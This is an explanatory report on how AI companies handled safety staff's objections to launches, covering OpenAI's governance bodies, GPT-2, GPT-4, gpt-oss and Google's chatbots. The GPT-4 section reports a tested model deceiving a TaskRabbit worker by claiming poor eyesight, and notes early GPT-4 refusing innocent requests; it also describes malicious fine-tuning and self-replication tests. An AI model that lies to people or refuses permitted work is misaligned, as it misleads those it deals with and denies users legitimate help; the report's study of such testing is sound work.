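# When AI safety staff raised concerns: what happened to the launches

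## How launches are decided, and how to tell whether an objection mattered

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta, employ people to find out what harm a model could do before the public gets it. Some test models, some research ways to make them safer, and some write policy on what a model may do. The term *safety staff* covers all of them, but not outside specialists hired for a particular test. A *launch* means making a model, update or feature available to people outside the company. Since 2019, safety staff have objected to a number of planned launches. Sometimes the company then changed its plans, and sometimes it went ahead.

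Whether a launch was delayed is not a reliable sign of whether an objection mattered. A company may lack the servers to run a model that worried its testers, and hold it back for that reason. It may also launch on schedule with a filter that a tester had demanded, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

### From training to launch

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Along the way, staff run *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One of OpenAI's, for example, measures how well a model can troubleshoot the laboratory steps of making a biological weapon. Staff can compare evaluation scores from one model to the next. In *red teaming*, which is less scripted, testers try to make the model cause harm or break its rules.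 This can reveal failures that nobody had thought to write a test for.

The company may then try the model on a small share of its users. In an *A/B test*, some users get the new version and others get the old one, and the company measures their reactions. Those reactions are good evidence of what people like, which can differ from what is good for them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path to launch into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (how far their behaviour matches what developers and users intend) and monitors them closely. Schedules can be tighter than this outline suggests. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after one week of safety tests, and later that month it promised additional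 time for safety testing before major launches (OpenAI, 2024). Developers usually accompany a major launch with a *system card*, which reports the model's safety tests.

### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's main published document on how it decides launches is the Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties releases to measured levels of severe risk. In the first version, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored above "medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back down. The company replaced those levels in April 2025, and the new version was still in force in September 2026.

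OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" capability if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

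Staff run automated evaluations on every covered model, having decided beforehand which scores would suggest it has reached a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of the company's own safety leaders, which can ask for deeper research such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. If safeguards are necessary, staff write a second report on how severe harm could happen, which safeguards protect against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend the launch, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions.

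OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot block a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation, so the SAG cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". This discretion gives some support to the conclusion stated in the title of Coggins, Saeri and colleagues' 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

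The board oversees the chief executive and can reverse a launch decision. It acts through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose powers have grown. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent, under Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. A year later the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote the committee's power to halt releases into the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit corporation.

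People disagree about how much independent power the committee has. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. It also noted that every member except Kolter sits on the for-profit company's board.

Many objections fall outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in 2025, saying such risks do not meet its definition of severe harm. A chatbot that flatters its users or forms romantic attachments with them would rarely meet that definition either. In an interview published in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter described the SSC's remit as far wider, covering "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Still, an objection about a chatbot's manner probably leaves fewer written records than one about bioweapons.

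Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes both training and release conditional on safeguards, and calls for stricter ones as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing policies of this kind. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them. OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

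### Six things that can happen to a launch

A company *stops* a launch when it drops the planned release and sets no new date. It *delays* a launch when it still plans to release the same product, but later. It *restricts* a launch when it releases the product to fewer people than planned or without some of its capabilities. It *adds safeguards* when it releases the product to its intended users with protections that were not in the original plan, such as a filter or a monitoring system. A launch goes ahead *unchanged* when the objection does not change the timing, the audience or the product. A company *reverses* a launch when it withdraws the product after release or goes back to an earlier version. It cannot reverse the launch of an *open-weight model*, because it has published the model's trained parameters for anyone to copy.

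One launch can have several of these outcomes, such as a delay, added safeguards and a restriction. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its new flagship model, and had strengthened the model's protections in the meantime. It also wrote that only a group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

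### What it takes to show that an objection changed a launch

In every case, whether an objection mattered depends on what would have happened to the launch without it. Nobody can rerun a launch to find out, but four conditions together make a reasonable test.

1. The objection came before the decision.
2. It reached the person or body that decided.
3. The plan changed.
4. No other cause explains the change as well.

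People who resign often explain their worries in public months after the launch that troubled them. If they first raised those worries when they left, the worries cannot have affected the launch. Evidence that an objection could have affected a launch must come from before the decision, such as a dated message, a meeting or a test report.

An objection must also reach the person who decides on the launch. A tester may tell a manager who never passes the concern on, so the chief executive never hears it. This is a different fault in the company from overruling an objection. OpenAI's formal procedure helps here, at least in principle, because the company undertakes to document the reports that reach the SAG and the group's reasoning.

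Showing that a launch plan changed requires knowing the original plan. Companies seldom publish release dates in advance, so the only evidence of a delay may be someone's later recollection of the planned date. An internal schedule would establish that date if it became public.

Ruling out other causes is the hardest part. Four rivals come up again and again:

- *An unfinished product.* A model that ignores instructions is a safety problem and also a bad product, and a company might hold it back for commercial reasons alone.
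- *Lack of computing power.* A company needs enough chips to serve a new model to millions of people. Safeguards use chips too: Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, so waiting for safeguards and waiting for capacity can be hard to separate.
- *Legal exposure.* OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy Californian and European law, and Not For Private Gain point out that a breach of it can bring penalties in California. A warning from safety staff may then carry weight because the lawyers fear a fine.
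- *Publicity.* OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, noted.

These causes can also work together. If a legal risk existed for months and the company acted only after a tester documented it, the objection made a difference even though the company's motive was legal. A sensible test is whether the other cause alone would have produced the same change at the same time.

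Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is good but incomplete evidence that the SSC's requests delayed launches. He was a witness in the suit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman and the company. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, he said that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had ended up causing delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. The requests came before final review, from a body with power over the release, and delays followed. But the public does not know which models these were or what reasons the committee gave, so outsiders cannot check whether something else caused the delays. It is also unclear whether any employee's objection led to the requests, because the committee consists of board members, who may have acted on their own doubts.

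### Which evidence deserves more trust

The best evidence of whether an objection mattered comes from court records and internal documents written at the time of the decision. An email sent the week before a launch was written without hindsight, and a witness under oath faces cross-examination and the threat of perjury. But the lawyers on each side choose what the jury sees. Musk's team called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, to testify in the Musk case, Piedmont Exedra reported. This is no reason to doubt her, but that side was less likely to call employees with happier memories. Documents can also leave things out, because people who expect a lawsuit stop writing things down.

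The next kind of evidence is what named insiders say outside court. They risk their reputations by speaking, and colleagues can contradict them. But most saw only part of the process. A tester, for example, knows what she reported but may have to guess why the executives acted as they did. Insiders may also remember the launch as more reckless than it was if they left in anger, or have a reason to remember it favorably if they still own shares in the company.

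Company statements rank third. They are fairly reliable on facts that outsiders can check, such as the date of a release or who has access, but much less reliable on motives, because a company has an incentive to describe a delay as prudence. In *Path to Astra*, for instance, OpenAI explains in detail which protections it added, but gives no original release date and mentions no employee who asked for more time. Even a reader who accepts that the company delayed the work can't tell whether anyone had to argue for the delay.

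Anonymous sources are the weakest evidence, because readers cannot judge how close the sources were to the decision or what they wanted from the story, even if the reporter knows who they are. People who lost an argument also have more reason to talk to a journalist than the winners do. For some episodes, though, anonymous sources are the only evidence available.

This order is a starting point and may not hold in every case. For example, a company's admission that it ignored its own testers is stronger evidence than a named employee's second-hand account, because the admission hurts the company.

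### The cases nobody hears about

Even perfect evidence about every public case would leave out the cases that never became public. In the autumn of 2025 Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or modified a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later he testified that there had been two formal requests for delay. Before the trial, anyone counting such requests from public sources would have found none.

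Public cases can overstate how often companies overrule safety staff. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff across the industry raise twenty objections, and companies heed ten and overrule ten. Staff who got their way go back to work, and only one of those ten cases becomes public. Staff who were overruled may resign, talk to reporters or give evidence in court, and five of those ten cases become public. Five of the six public cases would then be overruled objections, even though companies overruled only half of all objections.

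| Invented example | Objections | Share that becomes public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeded | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Overruled | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

The public record then contains six cases, and in five of them the company overruled its safety staff. A careful reader who trusts it will wrongly conclude that companies overrule their safety staff 83% of the time, even though all six reports are accurate.

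The arithmetic has a simple general form. Take the true odds of overruled to heeded objections and multiply them by the ratio of the two publicity rates:

odds in the public record = true odds × (publicity rate of overruled cases ÷ publicity rate of heeded cases)

In the example that is 1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.1), or five to one. In principle one could calculate the true ratio from the published one, but nobody knows the real publicity rates, and the result depends heavily on them. If both kinds of case surfaced equally often, the same six cases would imply that companies overrule five in six objections. If overruled cases surfaced ten times as often as heeded ones, they would imply that companies overrule only one in three.

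Companies' announcements of their own restraint bias the record the other way. Suppose, still in the invented example, that companies publicise four more of the objections they heeded. The record now holds five heeded and five overruled cases, an even split that happens to match the truth. Suppose they also announce four delays as safety decisions when the real cause was an unfinished product. The record then appears to hold nine heeded objections and five overruled ones, so the overruled share drops to 36%. Leaks and lawsuits had left the record short of heeded cases, but these last four announcements add false ones, and the only way to remove them is to check each launch for other causes of the delay.

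## Delays OpenAI announced itself: GPT-2, GPT-4 and its 2025 open-weight model

Before 2026, OpenAI held back three well-known models and gave safety as a reason: GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published much about what its staff tested during these delays but very little about who asked for them.

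### GPT-2: from refusal to staged release

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and could continue a prompt for a page or more in coherent prose. On 14 February 2019 the company announced that it would not release this version and published only a research paper and a model about 8% of the size. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

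The announcement contained no timetable. OpenAI called the decision an "experiment", said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it in public again six months later. In February, then, the launch of the full model counted as stopped. In May, OpenAI "revised its stance", in MIT Technology Review's words, and adopted a *staged release*, publishing larger and larger versions over time. By November it was writing of its "original staged release plan", which suggests that the nine months were planned from the start, but nothing in the February announcement supports that.

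The sizes and months below come from OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Synced (2019) dated the final release to 5 November. The scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated how believable GPT-2's text was.

| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
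| 124 million | February | not given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The Cornell result made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters had raised the score by 0.65 points, while going to 1.5 billion raised it by only another 0.19. But the same numbers weaken the case for the last three months of the delay, because if the 774-million version was almost as convincing, OpenAI had already taken most of the risk by releasing it in August.

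Other tests were less reassuring. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped to select the samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the text from the largest version, but it had estimated that a detector in real use might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The company had warned in August that a partner's findings could change its plan to release the full model within a few months, but they did not change it.

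OpenAI's staff looked for signs of actual misuse on public forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was building a tool to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They attributed the interest to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have caused some of the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

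This evidence is limited because state-backed groups are hard to observe on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public had no access to the largest version until November, so the scant sign of misuse on forums could mean either that the danger was never serious or that withholding the model had worked.

Meanwhile, withholding the full model offered less protection as others built their own. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, of Brown University, published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. When OpenAI released the full model, it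 said that although larger models had come out since August, it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case.

Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the threat from GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Packt Hub collected similar posts, including one in which the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing replication. The Decoder was still citing GPT-2 as a case of successful marketing when it criticised the testing of GPT-4o.

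OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking media had never been so easy and that developers should consider how people would misuse what they release. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern who had worked on dialogue systems recalled being "pretty shocked" by how good the model's writing was.

A desire for publicity explains OpenAI's dramatic announcement about GPT-2 fairly well. It explains the following months less well, because negotiating legal agreements with four research institutions attracts little press coverage. OpenAI may have both wanted attention and been worried, and there isn't enough evidence to separate the two motives completely.

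Nobody had to fight for the GPT-2 delay, at least not in public. The seven people who signed the February announcement included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy. They thanked Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and Tasha McCauley, a board member, for comments on drafts. The people worried about the launch were largely the people who could decide on it, so this is a poor test of what happens when safety staff disagree with their bosses. OpenAI reported no change to the model over the nine months, but it released the detector, a large set of sample outputs for researchers, and a document on the model's biases.

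### GPT-4: what six months of testing changed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company wrote in the system card accompanying the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. It later spent one week on safety tests for GPT-4o.

Starting in August, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education to red-team early versions of GPT-4. Staff used the results to choose what to measure and what to fix. In one exercise, testers asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research, though many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors. Another tester connected the model to chemistry tools and got it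 to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was harmless, but the method could also work for a dangerous compound.

Staff then trained the model to behave differently. Part of this was the usual method, in which people rank several answers and training pushes the model towards those they prefer. OpenAI added an automatic judge, itself a copy of GPT-4, which worked in three steps:

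1. The judge received a request, the model's answer and a set of written rules.
2. It sorted the answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply.
3. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests, and for *not* refusing harmless ones.

The last reward was necessary because the early model also turned down innocent requests.

OpenAI published answers from an early version of GPT-4 next to those from the launch version. When asked how to launder money without detection, the early version gave advice and the launch version refused. When asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not remove, the launch version still wrote a statement of "strong disagreement and dislike". OpenAI said it had picked these examples by hand, so they can't show how often the model improved. The launch version also scored 19 percentage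 points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, but GPT-3.5 is an older model, so the gap does not measure how much GPT-4 improved over the six months.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence that the product changed than anything in the GPT-2 case. Outside testers reported problems before the launch, staff worked on them, and at least some of the answers changed. Murgia (2023), who covered the testers for the Financial Times, wrote that their findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public version. OpenAI claimed only that it had reduced many of the risks the experts identified, and said that "many risks still remain".

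The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested earlier versions of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. It examined whether they could copy themselves to new computers and acquire money and other resources without help. In one task the model persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve an "are you a robot?" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. But the final version, which OpenAI had not given ARC, was better at solving problems and could work with longer texts, both of which matter for those abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and train it further for the task, but it launched GPT-4 before that was done.

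OpenAI said it waited six months to release GPT-4 partly because of what it called *acceleration risk*, the possibility that the model would set off a race in which companies lowered their safety standards and powerful AI arrived sooner. It recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how different launch plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that a quieter launch would too. OpenAI's account doesn't say how large they expected either effect to be.

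OpenAI had commissioned advice on when to launch, and the forecasters' answer favoured waiting, but the company launched in March anyway. It did not overrule anyone in the usual sense, because the forecasters were not safety staff and had answered a question rather than raised an objection. Their answer is more believable because OpenAI published it, and the company deserves credit for doing so.

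It's much harder to know whether the six months happened because safety staff asked for them. OpenAI describes them as its own decision, and without an original launch date, outsiders can't tell how much of the period was a delay. OpenAI may equally have needed part of that time to finish the product, since a model that invents facts and refuses innocent requests is hard to sell.

### ChatGPT and the India test, in the same months

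GPT-4 was still in testing when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, on 30 November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified in the Musk case in May 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also reports that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reason to favour his side. Helen Toner, another former board member, has no such tie and said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had not known about the launch in advance. She is not neutral either, because she had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and around the time of the interview she and McCauley argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

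Neither woman described an objection from safety staff. They complained that the board did not know about the launch, so it could not have delayed it. Almost four years earlier, a board member had commented on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement.

The ChatGPT launch also fits badly with OpenAI's concern about racing. The company spent months testing GPT-4, partly to avoid setting off a race, but during those months it released a free chatbot that was far easier to use than anything it had released before. Anthropic also had a chatbot in 2022 but had not yet released it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that "recent deployments" had taught it the limits of a quiet launch when a new ability is easy to use. It did not name them, but ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a modest "research preview", is the obvious candidate. The launch did benefit safety in one way, because OpenAI used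 data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to make fewer false statements.

Some members of the public may have used GPT-4 before OpenAI considered it ready. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. According to several accounts, the test used GPT-4 without the board's approval. Even a test on the public counts as a launch, so by these accounts GPT-4's launch began months before March 2023.

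The most detailed account is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised by the Indian news site Madhyamam Online. The investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". The summary also states that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps staff gave the advice without telling the executives. If so, their objection did not meet the second condition, because it never reached anyone who could have stopped Microsoft.

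Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. This is strong evidence that the test took place, since Microsoft had to contradict its own denial. The only public evidence that the approval was missing is the word of people at OpenAI.

The other accounts add limited evidence. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, raised the test in a letter to Altman but relied on press reports. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, described signs that the chatbot was running there by late November 2022 and already behaving badly. That supports the date of the test and suggests there were problems for a safety review to find.

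Other episodes cast doubt on how much influence the Deployment Safety Board had at OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the company's board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in May 2026 that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Murati's claim deserves more weight because she was under oath, while Hagey drew on insider accounts. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month, but the verdict did not depend on whether either story was true (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI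 and Sam Altman*, 2026).

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 still matters, but the six months of caution applied only to the model's official launch. Testers could delay that launch and still have no influence over ChatGPT or over what Microsoft did with a copy of the same model.

### gpt-oss: two postponements in 2025

Once a company releases an open-weight model, it cannot withdraw it or stop people from training away its refusals, so its only chance to be careful is before release. Even a cautious plan can fail if the parameters leak early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

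OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 when it announced one for the summer of 2025. Altman publicly postponed it twice. In June he moved the release to later in the summer, saying the research team had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. This was a product decision, and he did not cite safety. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed the model again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He set no new date and noted that OpenAI could not take the weights back once it published them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

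It is unclear whether OpenAI changed its launch plan for GPT-4, but the July postponement of the open-weight model was a real change of plan because Altman had already given a date. It delayed the launch by about three weeks.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested the model. They assumed someone would try to make it dangerous, so they tried to do so first. They used what they called *malicious fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further to be as capable as possible at something harmful. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece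 of text.

The researchers compared the resulting models with others on tests of severe risk. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" capability in both areas under its Preparedness Framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

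This was a harder test than asking the unmodified model for dangerous information, because it included the risk that an attacker would train the model further. But the comparisons are less reassuring than they look. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut them off, which it can't do with an open-weight model, so two models with equal scores would not be equally safe. Comparing a new model with those already available can also hide how small increases in risk add up. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little, but after ten such releases the public may have something that nobody would have agreed to release in one step.

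Outside reviewers checked the method before the launch. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, reviewers from METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. It ran new experiments, replaced an outdated virology test and explained its assumptions more clearly. These changes improved the evidence for the decision but did not make the model safer.

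There is no public information on whether any employee asked for the July postponement. OpenAI's own safety staff ran the tests for this danger, and some of them may have told Altman that they needed more time. He may also have decided on his own, since he had reason to fear a mistake he could not undo. He announced the delay himself, and there is no sign that anyone in the leadership resisted it. Without the delay, OpenAI would probably have released much the same model three weeks earlier, knowing less about what it could do.

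## Google: a chatbot held back in 2020, another released over objections in 2023

In 2020 Google's executives refused to release a chatbot that its researchers wanted the public to try. In 2023 they released another, Bard, after two of the company's reviewers recommended against it. Google had a procedure for reviewing AI products both times, so the procedure alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

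Google's review procedure dates from 2018, when employees protested against a Pentagon contract and the company responded with AI principles. These include commitments to build and test AI for safety and to avoid unfair bias. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, founded a team called Responsible Innovation to apply them. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) reports that the team sometimes blocked projects, including image generators and voice software that people could have used for deepfakes. But most product teams did not have to ask for a review.

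### Meena and LaMDA

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer. It was a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which people judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Averaged across the two questions, 79% of Meena's replies passed, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best rival chatbot. The judges were not asked whether a reply could hurt anyone, although the full version of Meena had a filter for toxic answers.

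Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020 but did not let the public use it. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in the announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, that there would be no demo for now because of the challenges of safety and bias. They added that Google might publish the model "in the coming months" to help other researchers. Google was describing its own motives, but it did so almost three years before ChatGPT was released, when it had no need to explain losing its lead.

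The fullest account of why Google held Meena back is a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the newspaper that the team had proposed releasing it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. He said Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Three unnamed people later told The New York Times much the same. Google's spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons".

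De Freitas kept working on the chatbot with Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. They renamed it LaMDA. According to unnamed people in the same investigation, the two pushed Google to give outside researchers access, offer a public demo, and build LaMDA into its voice assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Executives turned them down several times, at least once citing safety and fairness.

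LaMDA did have safety problems, and its developers described them in print. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explained how the system chose a reply:

1. The model wrote several candidate replies.
2. It estimated how safe each one was, having learned from crowdworkers' ratings, and discarded those below a threshold.
3. It ranked the rest by quality and chose the best.
4. It could then look up facts and correct the reply before the user saw it.

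For the safety ratings, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model, some of them meant to provoke harmful replies. The training made LaMDA much safer, but it still did far worse than the crowdworkers. Known sources supported only 73% of its replies about the outside world. Thoppilan and colleagues also warned that people might mistake such a system for a human or credit it with a personality. De Freitas and Shazeer both co-wrote the paper, so the dispute was probably less about whether LaMDA had faults than about whether the public could try it anyway.

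That makes it unlikely that safety was a pretext, but Google also had commercial reasons for caution. Its parent company's revenue was nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, and people familiar with the company said executives feared that a public demo could damage that business. WIRED reported in *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger* that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, was still worried about the company's reputation in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot that insulted people would have been bad for both users and Google, and the available evidence can't separate the two concerns.

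No public account names a member of the safety staff who opposed releasing Meena, or the executive who made the decision. Google could evidently be cautious about launching chatbots, but its best-known critics of language models had little success inside the company. Late in 2020, Google blocked a paper on the dangers of these models by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. Both had left by the following February. Gebru said Google had fired her, which Google denied.

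By 2022 Google had come closer to a launch. It considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference that May, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that the model was sentient. He said Google dropped the idea because his claim was causing controversy internally. That explanation needs more support, because Google fired him that year and his account gives him a major role in the decision. In October, a month before ChatGPT's release, Google (2022) was inviting the public to try LaMDA, but only in AI Test Kitchen, a set of demos with safety filters and techniques for keeping conversations on topic. Users could rate a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

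### Character.AI: the launch moves elsewhere

De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave Google in 2021, before AI Test Kitchen opened. Chief executive Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay, according to the unnamed people cited by Fox Business, but he did not promise a release. They left late that year and founded Character Technologies in November. In 2022 the company launched Character.AI, which lets people create chatbots that play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist.

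The motive for leaving is better documented than most of this story. In a recorded interview, Shazeer said the two had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Founders may leave out other reasons for wanting to own a company.

The public got similar chatbots even though Google refused to release Meena and LaMDA. The refusal probably did reduce how many people used one at first, since a new company could not match the reach of Google's assistant. But it also moved the work to Character.AI, which was not bound by Google's AI principles. Thoppilan and colleagues had worried that people would attribute a personality to LaMDA, and Character.AI built its product around chatbots with personalities. If Google had allowed a small demo in 2020, the two researchers might have stayed and developed the chatbot under its reviewers, or might have left anyway when Google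 refused the next step.

A safety objection can therefore succeed in changing a launch and still do little to reduce the danger. How much it helps depends on whether the people who want to launch can take their knowledge elsewhere, and on how soon another company would have built the same thing.

### Bard: what employees and reviewers said

The success of ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, alarmed Google's leaders, who declared a "code red" by December. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, met the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of research and safety executives, and told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. This account comes from a recording of Gennai describing the meeting to her staff. The New York Times reviewed the recording for a report that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Gennai summarised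 Walker's message as "This is the company priority" and said that some of the executives had promised to maintain safety standards. The recording is only second-hand evidence of what Walker said, though it directly shows what the reviewers heard from their boss.

In December Gennai told her team that they might have to compromise too. Google scores products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. Child safety would still require 100%, she said, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. The quotation comes from an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

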